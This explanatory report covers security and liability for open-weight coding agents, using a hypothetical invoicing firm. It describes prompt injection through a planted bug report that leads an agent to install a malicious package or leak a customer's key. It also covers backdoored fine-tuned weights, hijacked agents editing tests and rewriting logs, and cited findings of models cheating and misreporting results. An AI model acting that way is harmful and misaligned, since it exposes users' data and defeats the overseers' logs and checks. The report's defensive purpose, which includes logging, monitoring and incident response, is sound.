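The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. A hijacked coding agent could meet both conditions, because the planted text provides the direction and the developer's laptop is already on the office network. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, the model's files are 1.5 terabytes, so a small firm would probably use it through a host, but the agent's commands would still run on the laptop.

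Moonshot tried to reduce this kind of risk in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it introduced in October 2026. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed hacking-related material from two phases of training while keeping the model's general coding skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. It still outperformed its predecessor.

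So the filtering left most of the hacking ability in place. A user can't simply leave it out, as they could an added filter. Restoring the lost ability would require retraining the model, and Moonshot's comparison doesn't show how much retraining that would take. The filtering also doesn't make the model ignore planted text. At best, it limits what a hijacked agent can work out for itself.

Kimi K3's licence conditions don't affect most users, and they constrain only people who respect them. Companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and very large products have to display the model's name. Moonshot could in principle use those agreements to require big hosts to monitor for abuse. TechInformed reports that the conditions don't apply to internal use, so Moonshot can't require the same of the invoicing firm.

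### Model servers left open to the internet

By default, Ollama accepts requests only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting can open it to the internet. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and the scanning company Censys found 175,108 open Ollama servers in 130 countries. More than 48% advertised support for tool calls.

The number open on any one day is probably much lower, since 36% of the servers appeared only once. A core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the sightings. But the survey left out vLLM and other serving software.

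In the survey, 48% of exposed servers advertised support for tool calls. SentinelLABS considers tool calling the most serious danger on exposed servers and describes the servers that support it as able to execute code. The 48% figure doesn't show that they can, because a tool call does nothing until a harness runs it, and it is unknown how many of these servers have a harness attached that can reach anything valuable.

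Even without a harness, an open server lets strangers use the owner's hardware for spam or phishing with no provider to stop them. At least 201 of the servers studied ran standard prompts that remove safety restrictions. Warning the owners is difficult because the researchers couldn't classify the networks of nearly a fifth of the servers.

The invoicing firm should let its model server accept requests only from the machines that run agents, and require a key from each. A developer can check this by trying to connect from a phone that isn't on the office network. She should repeat the test after every update or change to the router.

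### Giving the agent its own identity

If a developer starts the agent with her own GitHub login, GitHub records the agent's pushes as hers, and anyone who investigates later will struggle to separate her actions from the agent's. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns against sharing credentials this way and recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

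Much of the technology already exists. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities, so that one program can prove to another what it is.

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked how to apply identity and authorisation standards to agents and how to trace an agent's actions back to a person's authorisation. They received more than 600 responses. In October, NIST published ten design principles based partly on those responses. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that current standards don't fully meet all ten and that a practical guide is still to come.

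The invoicing firm can create a separate GitHub account for the script that opens pull requests, and give each run of the agent a number, without waiting for the guide. The script adds that number to the pull request, along with the name of the developer who started the run. If each run also has its own key for the model server, the firm can match the server's records to that run.

### What to record

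In *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, Kotz reports that two industry coalitions believe organisations must be able to reconstruct events and distinguish what a person intended from what the agent did. For a coding agent, this requires several kinds of record.

| Record | What it helps the firm find out |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the model file and chat template | Which model ran, and which other machines have it |
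| Versions and settings of the serving software and harness | Whether a parser, temperature or permission had changed |
| Every prompt as the server received it | Whether an instruction came from the developer or from issue 412 |
| The model's raw output | What the model produced that time; the same prompt may give a different answer later |
| Each tool call, its result and the time | What the harness ran, and in what order |
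| Each approval, with the text the approver saw | Whether a person agreed, and to what |
| The name of the credential used, without the secret itself | What to revoke |
| Network connections and file changes | What a script did after the harness started it |

Network records matter because a tool call may show only that the agent ran the test suite. If a hijacked agent has edited a test to contact an outside server, the connection appears only in the network records. The firm should also save messages before the harness shortens a long conversation, or the exact wording of the bug report may be lost.

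The agent's summary belongs in the log, but only as a record of what the agent told the developer. An attacker can make the agent leave things out of it, as in Fogel and colleagues' OpenHands experiment. An agent can also give a false account without an attacker's help. Chatham House cites research by the UK's AI Security Institute in which every model tested sometimes cheated to reach its goal. That is a good reason to check a claim such as "all tests pass" against the test output, even though cheating on a task isn't the same as misreporting it.

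Storage costs little. If each of the 500 daily requests contains 200 kilobytes of text, the prompts add up to 100 megabytes a day, or about 25 gigabytes in a working year. Saving repeated text only once would reduce that total considerably.

### Protecting the log and the people in it

A hijacked agent with a shell can delete or rewrite any log it can reach. In the invoicing firm's setup, the harness runs inside the virtual machine with the agent, so the harness's log is the easiest to alter. The best place for the main log is the model server, which is outside the virtual machine, receives every prompt and produces every response. The firm should copy the other records off the virtual machine as they are written, because it deletes the machine after each bug fix.

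A hash chain makes later changes visible. The logging software calculates a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function. Changing an old entry changes every hash after it. But an attacker who takes over the logging machine can recalculate the whole chain, so the firm should regularly send the latest hash elsewhere, such as to an account that only the owner can open. The chain also can't prove that the entries were true when the software wrote them. An agent that has tampered with the harness can log false tool results without breaking the chain.

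A detailed log is a target for thieves because it contains the firm's source code, any customer details in bug reports and any password the agent read. NIST notes that keys and tokens often end up in logs in readable form. The firm should replace known secrets with labels before saving an entry, though automatic searches for secrets miss some. It should also be cautious about sending the log to an outside monitoring service, especially if it chose a local model to keep its code in-house.

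The log also shows what each developer asked for and how quickly she clicked "allow". Staff should know that the firm keeps these records and who may open them. As a compromise, the firm could keep full prompts for 90 days and the rest of the log for a year. If it discovers an attack four months later, it will know which commands ran but may no longer have the text that caused them.

### Who watches, and who can stop the agent

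Before an organisation connects an agent to real data, it should name the people who monitor the agent, review incidents and can stop it, according to advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre summarised by TechInformed. In a firm of a dozen people, one person may do all of this, so that person needs a deputy.

Nobody will read 500 tool calls a day. Based on its published rate, the two-stage check from *SilentCall* would raise about nine false alarms a day at that volume, which is manageable but tiresome. A few simpler alerts need less attention: a blocked connection to an unknown address, an attempt to change a protected file, or any use of a fake login key left on the agent's machine as bait. Someone also has to receive these alerts outside working hours. The intruder at Hugging Face spread through several internal clusters over a weekend, and the company has since changed its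 alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Quitting the agent's harness may not stop a script that the agent started earlier. Shutting down the model server halts every agent in the firm, but it doesn't stop such a script either. If the agent runs on one of the firm's virtual machines, the surest way to stop both the agent and the script is to cut the machine's network connection and then pause the whole machine, which also preserves its memory as evidence.

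In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent goes beyond its instructions. The agencies call these "SI control incidents" because a recent executive order requires federal agencies to refer to AI as "super intelligence". The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection, since an attacker instructed the agent to take them.

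In the first hour of an incident, the invoicing firm may not know whether the agent followed an attacker's instructions or went wrong on its own. The practices include ways to shut agents down quickly and drills for doing so, which help in either case. A drill could be as simple as starting a harmless script through the agent and timing how long a colleague takes to stop it.

### An incident at the invoicing firm

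Suppose a developer with a deadline runs the agent on her own laptop instead of in the virtual machine. The agent fixes the tax bug in issue 412 and installs the stranger's package. The next morning, the firm's cloud provider reports a login from an unfamiliar country.

She disconnects the laptop from the network but leaves it switched on. From another computer, a colleague revokes every credential her account could access, including her GitHub login, cloud keys and package registry tokens, without waiting for proof that the attacker took each one. Hugging Face also revoked the secrets it knew were affected, then began replacing others as a precaution.

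The colleague then copies the logs and the laptop's disk before anyone cleans up, and turns off any automatic deletion. Hugging Face's language models helped its staff reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. The firm could use its Qwen model in the same way, but the log contains the text that hijacked the model. The model should have no tools while it analyzes the log, and a person should check its findings against the original entries.

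Next, the firm looks for other affected machines by searching the logs for any agent that read issue 412 and searching for other copies of the model by hash. A hash search will miss recompressed copies, so the colleague also has to ask who has Ollama on a laptop.

To find out whether the model file is at fault, he runs the agent on issue 412 on an isolated machine, fifty times with the firm's file and fifty times with a fresh download from Alibaba. If the agent often installs the package with both copies, the planted text is probably enough to explain the attack. If it does so only with the firm's copy, he should suspect the file.

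The firm wipes the laptop and reinstalls the operating system, since removing the package might leave other malicious software behind. Someone reviews every change pushed from that laptop or with the stolen login since the package was installed, and checks any release that included any of those changes. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists another step, confirming that the incident is contained before agents run again. For the firm, that means checking that the old credentials no longer work and that the package can't be installed in the new setup.

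The firm also has to tell its staff, any customers whose data the attacker could have reached, and the package registry, which can remove the package before it harms others. Some of these notices may have legal deadlines. The first notice can be short and admit what the firm doesn't yet know. In its first notice, Hugging Face said it was still assessing the effect on customers. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, thinks this was the right level of certainty, and points out that finding no bulk data theft in the logs doesn't prove that nothing was taken.

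### When the flaw is in the published weights

Suppose the tests show that Alibaba's original model installs almost any package if the bug report imitates a certain error message. The weakness then affects everyone who runs that model, and the invoicing firm may be the first to know.

How hard such a flaw is to fix depends on where it is. Users only had to update the library to fix the template flaw in llama-cpp-python. But correcting a faulty template at the source doesn't change the compressed copies that already contain it. To fix a weakness in the weights, the publisher has to retrain the model, and the new version may behave differently in other ways.

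The firm can report the problem privately to Alibaba and to the maker of its harness. Alibaba can retrain the model and put a warning on its download page. Hugging Face can flag copies it recognises, and hosts can replace the model on their own services. None of them can change or remove a copy that someone else has already downloaded, and they may not recognise a copy under another name. SentinelLABS argues that open-weight models need processes for disclosing flaws and coordinating a response. It found models in the same compressed format on 48% of the servers it surveyed, so one flaw in how those models process text could affect a large share of the servers at once.

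Researchers often keep a software flaw private until the supplier has fixed it, but this also works less well for open-weight models than for closed ones. A closed-model provider can fix its service before the details come out, which protects every customer. With open weights, many copies will still be vulnerable when the details are published, and some always will be. Publishing the exact wording of the attack helps deployers test their agents, but it also gives attackers a method that works on every copy that hasn't been replaced.

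A sensible compromise is to first publish which versions are affected and how to reduce the risk, and to share the working attack only with the publisher, large hosts and harness makers until a new version is available. The invoicing firm can protect itself before Alibaba releases a replacement by using a control outside the model to block new package installations.

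## Who answers for what the agent does

Suppose the tax-rate report has led the invoicing firm's agent to leak a customer's login key. The stranger wrote the instruction, Alibaba trained the model that followed it, the OpenCode team built the harness that ran the command, and the firm left the key where the agent could read it. Asking which of the four is responsible can mean asking who caused the harm, who could have prevented it, or who has to pay for it or report it.

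The party that caused a leak is often not the one that could most easily have prevented it, or the one that can compensate the customer. The stranger caused this leak on purpose, but the firm could most easily have prevented it, by keeping the key off the agent's machine. The customer can recover money only from someone it can identify, sue and collect from, and it probably can't do any of these with the stranger. Because the firm sells its software online, it may have customers in both the European Union and the United States, which have quite different rules.

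### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes between the provider of a model, the provider of a system built on it, and the deployer who uses the system. Giving the weights away doesn't free a model's provider from its duties. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that develops a model and uploads it to someone else's repository is still its provider. Alibaba, though based in China, is therefore the provider of a Qwen model it uploads to Hugging Face.

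The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duties of providers of general-purpose models. They must document the model for regulators, tell businesses that build on it about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU also need a representative inside it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers that don't comply.

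Publishers of open models do not have to write the documentation for regulators, provide the information for businesses or appoint a representative. To qualify for this exemption, they must let anyone use, change and pass on the model for free, and publish its weights, architecture and instructions for use. Those instructions must cover the model's capabilities and limitations, so the invoicing firm should still get some of the same information.

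A licence that requires very large users to sign a separate agreement doesn't qualify for the exemption. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 has this requirement, so K3 would seem not to qualify. The House Homeland Security Committee describes a wider shift towards such terms in new licences for Chinese models.

The exemption also excludes models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Publishers of such models must also test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The last duty fits open-weight models poorly because anyone can already download the weights.

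### When retraining makes someone a provider

Someone who retrains a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change is large. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission asks whether the retraining used more than a third of the computing that went into the original. A common estimate of that computing is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Fine-tuning normally leaves N unchanged, so the comparison comes down to the amount of text. If a Qwen model learned from 30 trillion tokens, the firm would have to train it on more than 10 trillion to cross the line. Fine-tuning on 10,000 solved coding tasks might take 100 million.

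If the firm can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model needed, it uses a fixed threshold. For a model without systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations. A model with 27 billion parameters would reach it after training on about 200 billion tokens. That is far less than 10 trillion, but still 2,000 times what the firm would use.

Cursor said the Kimi base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used for Composer 2. If so, the later training used about three times as much computing as the base did, or nine times the Commission's threshold. Cursor's developer would then be the provider of a new model if it offers Composer 2 in the EU, but its documentation duties would cover only its own changes.

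The amount of training is a poor measure of danger. Pallakonda and colleagues hid a harmful command in two Qwen models through ordinary fine-tuning, and an uploader who did the same would stay far below the guidelines' threshold. The guidelines aren't binding, however. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, and the Commission says its approach may change.

The guidelines also treat a deployer as a model's provider if it builds the model into a system in the EU when a publisher outside the EU has clearly ruled out use there. Tencent has excluded the EU in the licences of some of its Hunyuan models. A European firm should therefore check for such a clause before it downloads a model.

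### Deployers and the postponed dates

Most of the Act's duties for deployers apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Under Article 26, deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents.

An agent that fixes bugs in invoicing software isn't normally high-risk. The firm's main duty for such an agent is to support its staff's understanding of AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lightened even this duty. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient knowledge, but now they only have to take measures to develop it.

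If the firm started using the same agent to rank job applicants, it would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 25* explains that this happens when a deployer gives an existing system a high-risk purpose. The firm would then need a written agreement with the model's supplier about information and technical help. Makers of free open-source tools, such as the OpenCode team, are exempt from this requirement, but publishers of general-purpose models are not. A firm of a dozen people would probably struggle to get Alibaba to sign an agreement for a model it downloaded for free.

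The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards weren't ready. The table shows the main EU dates for AI models and software.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for those providers |
| 11 September 2026 | Security reports under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules, for products supplied from that day |
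| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, postponed from August 2026 |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, postponed from August 2027 |

### Compensation under the new Product Liability Directive

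The AI Act lets regulators impose fines but gives an injured person no right to compensation. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), provides that right. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, a date corrected from 9 December in May 2026.

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries were late in passing them. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished when less than four months remained, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress.

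The directive makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable even if the manufacturer was careful. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product, but doesn't mention model weights. A harness with a model inside is clearly software. A bare file of weights probably counts as software or as a component, but a court could decide otherwise because the directive excludes mere information. A model already on the market remains covered by the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

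The new rules cover a narrow range of harm, and only individuals can claim. The examples below assume that a defect in the invoicing firm's software caused the damage.

| What happened | Covered? |
|---|---|
| An update wiped the family photos on a customer's home computer | Yes, unless the customer could restore them at no cost |
| An update wiped a shop's accounts | No, because the shop used the data for business |
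| An attacker copied a customer's login key | No, because a leak isn't destruction or corruption of data |
| Wrong totals led a customer to overpay tax | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| The customer suffered a medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |

The directive therefore does not cover most of what can go wrong with a coding agent. A person whose data leaked may have a claim under data protection law, and the shop may have one under its contract with the firm.

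Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody developed or supplied it in the course of a commercial activity. According to the directive's recitals, uploading such software to an open repository doesn't by itself make the supply commercial. But a free supply can still be commercial. Alibaba gives Qwen weights away and also sells access to Qwen models, so a claimant could argue that the free weights are part of its business. A volunteer who maintains a plugin in her spare time would be exempt, but if the firm built her plugin into its invoicing software, the firm would be liable for the plugin's defects.

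If a security flaw makes a product defective, the manufacturer owes full compensation even when a criminal exploited the flaw. A court can reduce the amount if the injured person was careless, for instance by not installing an update. If the manufacturer withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes the product was defective, which gives manufacturers another reason to keep good logs.

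When a manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If the firm downloads a model directly from a Chinese company's page, there is no obvious importer. The AI Act also exempts many open models from the requirement to have a representative, so there may be no one in the EU to sue in the publisher's place.

### Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act

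The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security rules for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 has required manufacturers to report any flaw in their product that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident affecting its security, to the national incident response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of finding out and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due two weeks after a fix is available or, for an incident, a month after the fuller notice.

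The invoicing firm is a manufacturer under the Act if it sells software that customers install. A hijacked agent on a developer's laptop could lead to a reportable incident before any customer is harmed, because an attacker might be able to use her login to put malicious code into the next release. Small firms can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they still have to report.

A company that supplies a harness commercially has the same duty for flaws in it. Unpaid contributors to open-source projects don't have this duty, and organisations that support such projects without selling them have lighter duties.

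### The law in the United States

No federal statute settles who pays when an AI agent causes harm, so injured people rely mainly on state law, usually by claiming negligence. According to an analysis the California Legislature prepared for state lawmakers, a claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach was the actual and proximate cause of an injury that led to damages. A cause is "proximate" if its link to the injury is close enough for the law to count it, which usually depends on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm.

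Applied to AI, negligence law makes a developer or user liable if its oversight or use of the system fell below a reasonable standard of care. That standard can rise as knowledge of the risks spreads. A few years ago, a firm that gave an agent full access to a laptop and had it process bug reports from strangers could have called a hijacking unforeseeable. After so many public demonstrations and warnings, a court would be less likely to agree.

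In most states, the commercial seller of a defective product can also be liable even if it wasn't careless. But courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. These claims also generally cover injuries and damage to other property but not purely financial losses, which are often hard to recover in negligence too. A business whose key leaked would therefore look first at its contract with the invoicing firm.

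California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Defendants can still bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. In a Californian court, the invoicing firm couldn't argue that the Qwen model installed the package autonomously, but it could argue that OpenCode's software malfunctioned or that nobody could have expected the attack.

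California's AB 316 bars the defense that an AI acted autonomously, but it doesn't make anyone liable. The customer still has to prove negligence or some other ground for its claim. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from Assemblymember Krell's office, calls the law a "simple but powerful guardrail". Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* more accurately describes the ban as narrow but targeted.

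### American proposals

None of the following is law.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the newsletter Transformer in December 2026. The rule might not cover a hijacked agent, because the attacker intended the action even though the developer and the user didn't. That would depend on how the final text defines "unintended".

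The AI LEAD Act, a Senate proposal, would let people sue AI developers over defective products. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a deployer may be held liable to the same extent as the developer if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The deployer could then try to recover the developer's share. Bill text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee defines a deployer as anyone who uses or operates an AI system for their own or others' use, which would include the invoicing firm.

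By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's bill *SB3444* (2026) would protect the largest developers, those who make frontier models, from liability for critical harms if they didn't cause the harms intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements.

### What licences disclaim

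Many open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss and many of Alibaba's Qwen models, are released under the Apache License 2.0. The license provides the work on an "AS IS" basis, so the publisher doesn't promise that the model works, is safe or suits any purpose. It also excludes liability for damages under any legal theory, "whether in tort (including negligence), contract, or otherwise", except where the law requires liability, for example for deliberate or grossly negligent acts.

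OpenCode uses the shorter MIT licence, which rules out "any claim, damages or other liability" connected with the software. If the invoicing firm loses a week's work to a bug in OpenCode, it will probably have to bear that loss itself. This is reasonable for a free tool, since few volunteers would publish software if every user could claim damages from them.

Neither the Apache licence nor the MIT licence can take away the rights of someone who never accepted it. The Apache text limits only what contributors owe to "You", the person who uses the licence. The MIT wording is broader, but third parties, such as the people named on a customer's invoices, have never agreed to it. In the EU, the Product Liability Directive also prevents a manufacturer from using a contract to limit what it owes an injured person.

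The outsider may still have no claim, because it has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground. The licences also affect who ultimately pays. If the invoicing firm compensates a customer for a fault in OpenCode, the MIT licence will probably stop it from recovering the money from the people who wrote the faulty code. The EU directive explicitly allows a company that builds a small software maker's component into its product to waive, by contract, its right to recover compensation from that maker.

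If the firm gives its own customers a warranty when it passes the software on, the Apache licence also requires it to do so only on its own behalf and to protect the original contributors from any resulting claims. The AI LEAD Act would void terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability to deployers. It is unclear from Leake Andersson's summary whether an "as is" clause in a free licence would count as unreasonable.

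### Planted text leaks a customer's key

Suppose the leaked key gave access to a customer's account with a payment service, and the thief used it to take €40,000. The firm had stored the key in a settings file on a developer's laptop.

The firm should be able to tell from its logs whether the instruction came from issue 412 and whether the agent sent out the key. If the logs confirm a hijacking, the dispute will be about what the firm should have done. It will have to explain why the key was on that laptop, what the permission settings were and whether it had ever tested the agent with hostile bug reports.

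The firm is in a weak position if it ran the agent with the developer's full access, because moving the key elsewhere would have taken almost no effort. AB 316 prevents the firm from blaming the model's autonomy. The stranger's crime might not excuse it either, because the firm had to guard against crimes it should have foreseen.

A claim against Alibaba would be much harder. Attackers hijacked all 13 models in the Gray Swan competition, so the fact that a model followed planted text is weak evidence that it was defective. The customer could argue that Alibaba's model was far easier to hijack than others of its time, but in the EU a product isn't defective just because a better one exists. Even if the model were defective, the directive doesn't cover a leaked key.

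The firm can probably pay €40,000. If the laptop held keys for 200 customers with similar losses, the total would be €8 million. The firm has almost no assets and its insurance pays at most €1 million, so it would go bankrupt and each customer would recover an eighth of its losses.

### A fine-tuned copy carried planted behaviour

In another version, without the bug report, the firm installed a fine-tuned copy from an unknown account, and a hidden command in the copy's weights sent the key out.

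The decisive test is to run the firm's file and Alibaba's original side by side. If only the firm's file ever sends out keys, the fine-tuning is almost certainly the cause. The recorded hash shows that the firm's file is the one from that account, and Hugging Face may have records of who opened the account. The account's owner could still be innocent, since he may have passed on weights that someone else had tampered with.

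Whoever planted the command caused the harm and would owe compensation, but may well be anonymous. Alibaba can reply that its own model was clean. Under the EU directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as the manufacturer of the new version. But the directive may not cover an uploader who acted outside any business.

A claimant might still try to hold Alibaba liable. Where no product safety rule sets a threshold, a change counts as substantial only if the original manufacturer's risk assessment hadn't foreseen it. The claimant could argue that Alibaba foresaw fine-tuning, because it publishes weights partly so that people will fine-tune them. Alibaba would answer that it had foreseen fine-tuning but not sabotage and, as a separate defence, that the defect arose only after release, and it would probably win.

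That leaves the firm, which in a negligence claim would have to show that it checked the file as well as a small company reasonably could. Picking the copy with the most downloads wouldn't be enough. But a firm that compared the template, watched how the model behaved with dummy tools and limited its access might not have been careless. The customer's only good claim would then be against someone it can't find.

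The firm's position is worse if the hidden behaviour damages its product. If the model added code to an update and that code wiped a customer's family photos, the firm would be liable under the EU directive even if it had been careful, because it is the manufacturer of its invoicing software. It could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Germany is keeping this defence, according to Reed Smith, while Finland has long excluded it. Even in Germany the defence would probably fail, because the defect was in the released code, where a reviewer could have read it.

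### The harness ignored its own permission setting

In the last version, the firm had forbidden the agent to open anything outside the project folder. OpenCode opened the settings file there anyway.

The firm needs its exact configuration and the harness's version number, and someone should try to reproduce the fault on a clean machine. The firm also needs to check the log against the documentation. If a later "allow" rule cancelled the ban, or the agent read the file through a Python script that OpenCode's path rules can't catch, the harness worked as documented and the firm expected too much of it. The version number also shows whether the firm had failed to install a security update.

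If the bug is genuine, the harness maker caused the failure and could have prevented it with a test, but it may still owe nothing. The MIT licence blocks the firm's claim. The customer isn't bound by the licence, but in the US it would have to persuade a court that the maker of a free tool owed a duty to strangers for purely financial losses. In the EU, the directive doesn't cover the leak. If the harness maker supplies OpenCode commercially, the Cyber Resilience Act would require it to report the bug once it learned that attackers were exploiting it, but reporting wouldn't compensate the firm or the customer.

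The firm has a better defence here than in the other two versions, because it chose a sensible setting and the software disregarded it. A court might still find that a key of that value needed more than one barrier. If not, the customer would bear the loss unless its contract with the firm provided otherwise. The harness maker is a two-person open-source project, so it probably couldn't pay €40,000 even if the court blamed it.

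### Making deployers pay

The deployer chooses the model, the tools and the data, including whether the agent can reach anything worth stealing. When the agent runs on the deployer's own server, only the deployer can watch what it does. In experiments by Aljumaily and colleagues, a strict monitor stopped most attacks without any change to the model. Deployers who must pay for the damage from leaks have a reason to set up such limits and to prefer models that are hard to hijack, which gives publishers a reason to train such models.

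The best objection to making the deployer pay for everyone else's faults is that it often knows least about what it is running. It can't interpret the weights, and it may have no practical way to find planted behaviour. Such a rule could also ruin it. Suppose a court under the AI LEAD Act put 70% of the blame for a $500,000 loss on a publisher abroad and 30% on the invoicing firm. If the court couldn't reach the publisher, the firm might have to pay the full amount and then try to recover $350,000 abroad.

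The argument for holding deployers responsible is strong when harm comes from the access they gave their agents, but much weaker when it comes from hidden faults that a careful deployer would have missed. Compulsory insurance would make deployers better able to pay, but insurers would first need to know how often such losses happen, and there is little public data on that.

### Making harness makers pay

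A harness maker can protect thousands of deployers with one update, whereas deployers have to tighten their settings one by one. Because permission checks are ordinary code, harness makers can also test a ban on reading a file far more easily than they can test whether a model will resist malicious instructions in every possible bug report. Harness makers also choose the defaults, which many users never change.

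On the other hand, many harnesses are free, and some of their makers earn nothing from them. If makers faced claims from every deployer's customers, some would stop publishing their harnesses. Others would protect themselves by having the harness ask the user to approve every action. People who face constant prompts tend to approve dangerous commands too, so this would shift the blame to the user without reducing the danger much.

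The EU's distinction between commercial and non-commercial supply answers part of this objection, because it holds businesses liable but spares volunteers. *Recital 89* of the AI Act similarly encourages developers of free tools to document their work but doesn't oblige them to meet the duties of other suppliers. But a hobby project can have more users than a commercial product, and a flaw in it can do just as much damage.

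It would be reasonable to hold a business liable when its harness breaks a permission rule it advertised. Unsafe defaults are a harder case because the documentation usually discloses them and some users want them.

### Making publishers pay

A publisher decides whether to release a model and can't take it back. It is also best placed to train the model to resist planted text before millions of people download it. If it faces no consequences for the harm a model causes, it has less reason to delay a release for more testing.

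The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has drafted a model bill, which is a proposed text for lawmakers and not law. For five years after releasing a model's weights, a developer would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model or versions derived from it. Victims wouldn't have to prove negligence or a defect. Deployers, toolmakers, distributors and universities would be exempt.

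A leaked key isn't a catastrophe, so this bill wouldn't help the invoicing firm's customer. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) covers product liability more generally. It treats the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else alters the model "substantially and unforeseeably". Fine-tuning an open-weight model is foreseeable, so under that wording a publisher could remain liable for many versions it has never seen. The victim could recover the full amount from any one of the developers, distributors and deployers, who would then divide it among themselves according to their part in the harm.

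The main objection to holding publishers liable is that they don't control how people use their models. The tests of OpenClaw and KimiClaw suggest that the tools and settings around a model can greatly affect how often attacks succeed. A publisher that had to pay for every careless setup might offer its next model only through its own service. The invoicing firm would then lose the privacy and control that made it choose open weights. The cost would also fall unevenly, because an American court can collect from OpenAI far more easily than from a Chinese company with no assets in the country. If American publishers withdrew, deployers might turn to models whose makers are even harder to sue.

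Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that liability after the fact is inadequate for frontier developers and in some respects perverse, because society relies on those same developers to discover the risks. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to check their work before harm occurs. Checking open-weight models before release has the further advantage that the publisher can still act on the result.

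Holding the publisher strictly liable is easier to defend for catastrophes than for every leaked key. The publisher should take the most care before releasing a model that could cause a catastrophe, and a small deployer could never pay for the damage. But a catastrophe could also bankrupt the publisher, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent losses larger than it could pay.

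### When nobody can pay

Each of these rules leaves some victims without compensation, because the anonymous uploader can't be found, the volunteer has no money, or the careful deployer may have done nothing wrong. The EU directive allows but doesn't require member states to compensate people when the liable party is insolvent or when nobody is liable under its rules, preferably without using public revenue. The directive covers only the types of damage it lists.

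A country could pay for such a scheme with a levy on companies that sell AI models, hosting or harnesses. Victims would no longer need to find a solvent defendant to be compensated. But a flat levy would charge a careful company as much as a careless one, so it would do little to prevent future leaks. The scheme could reduce that problem by recovering the compensation from anyone shown to be at fault.
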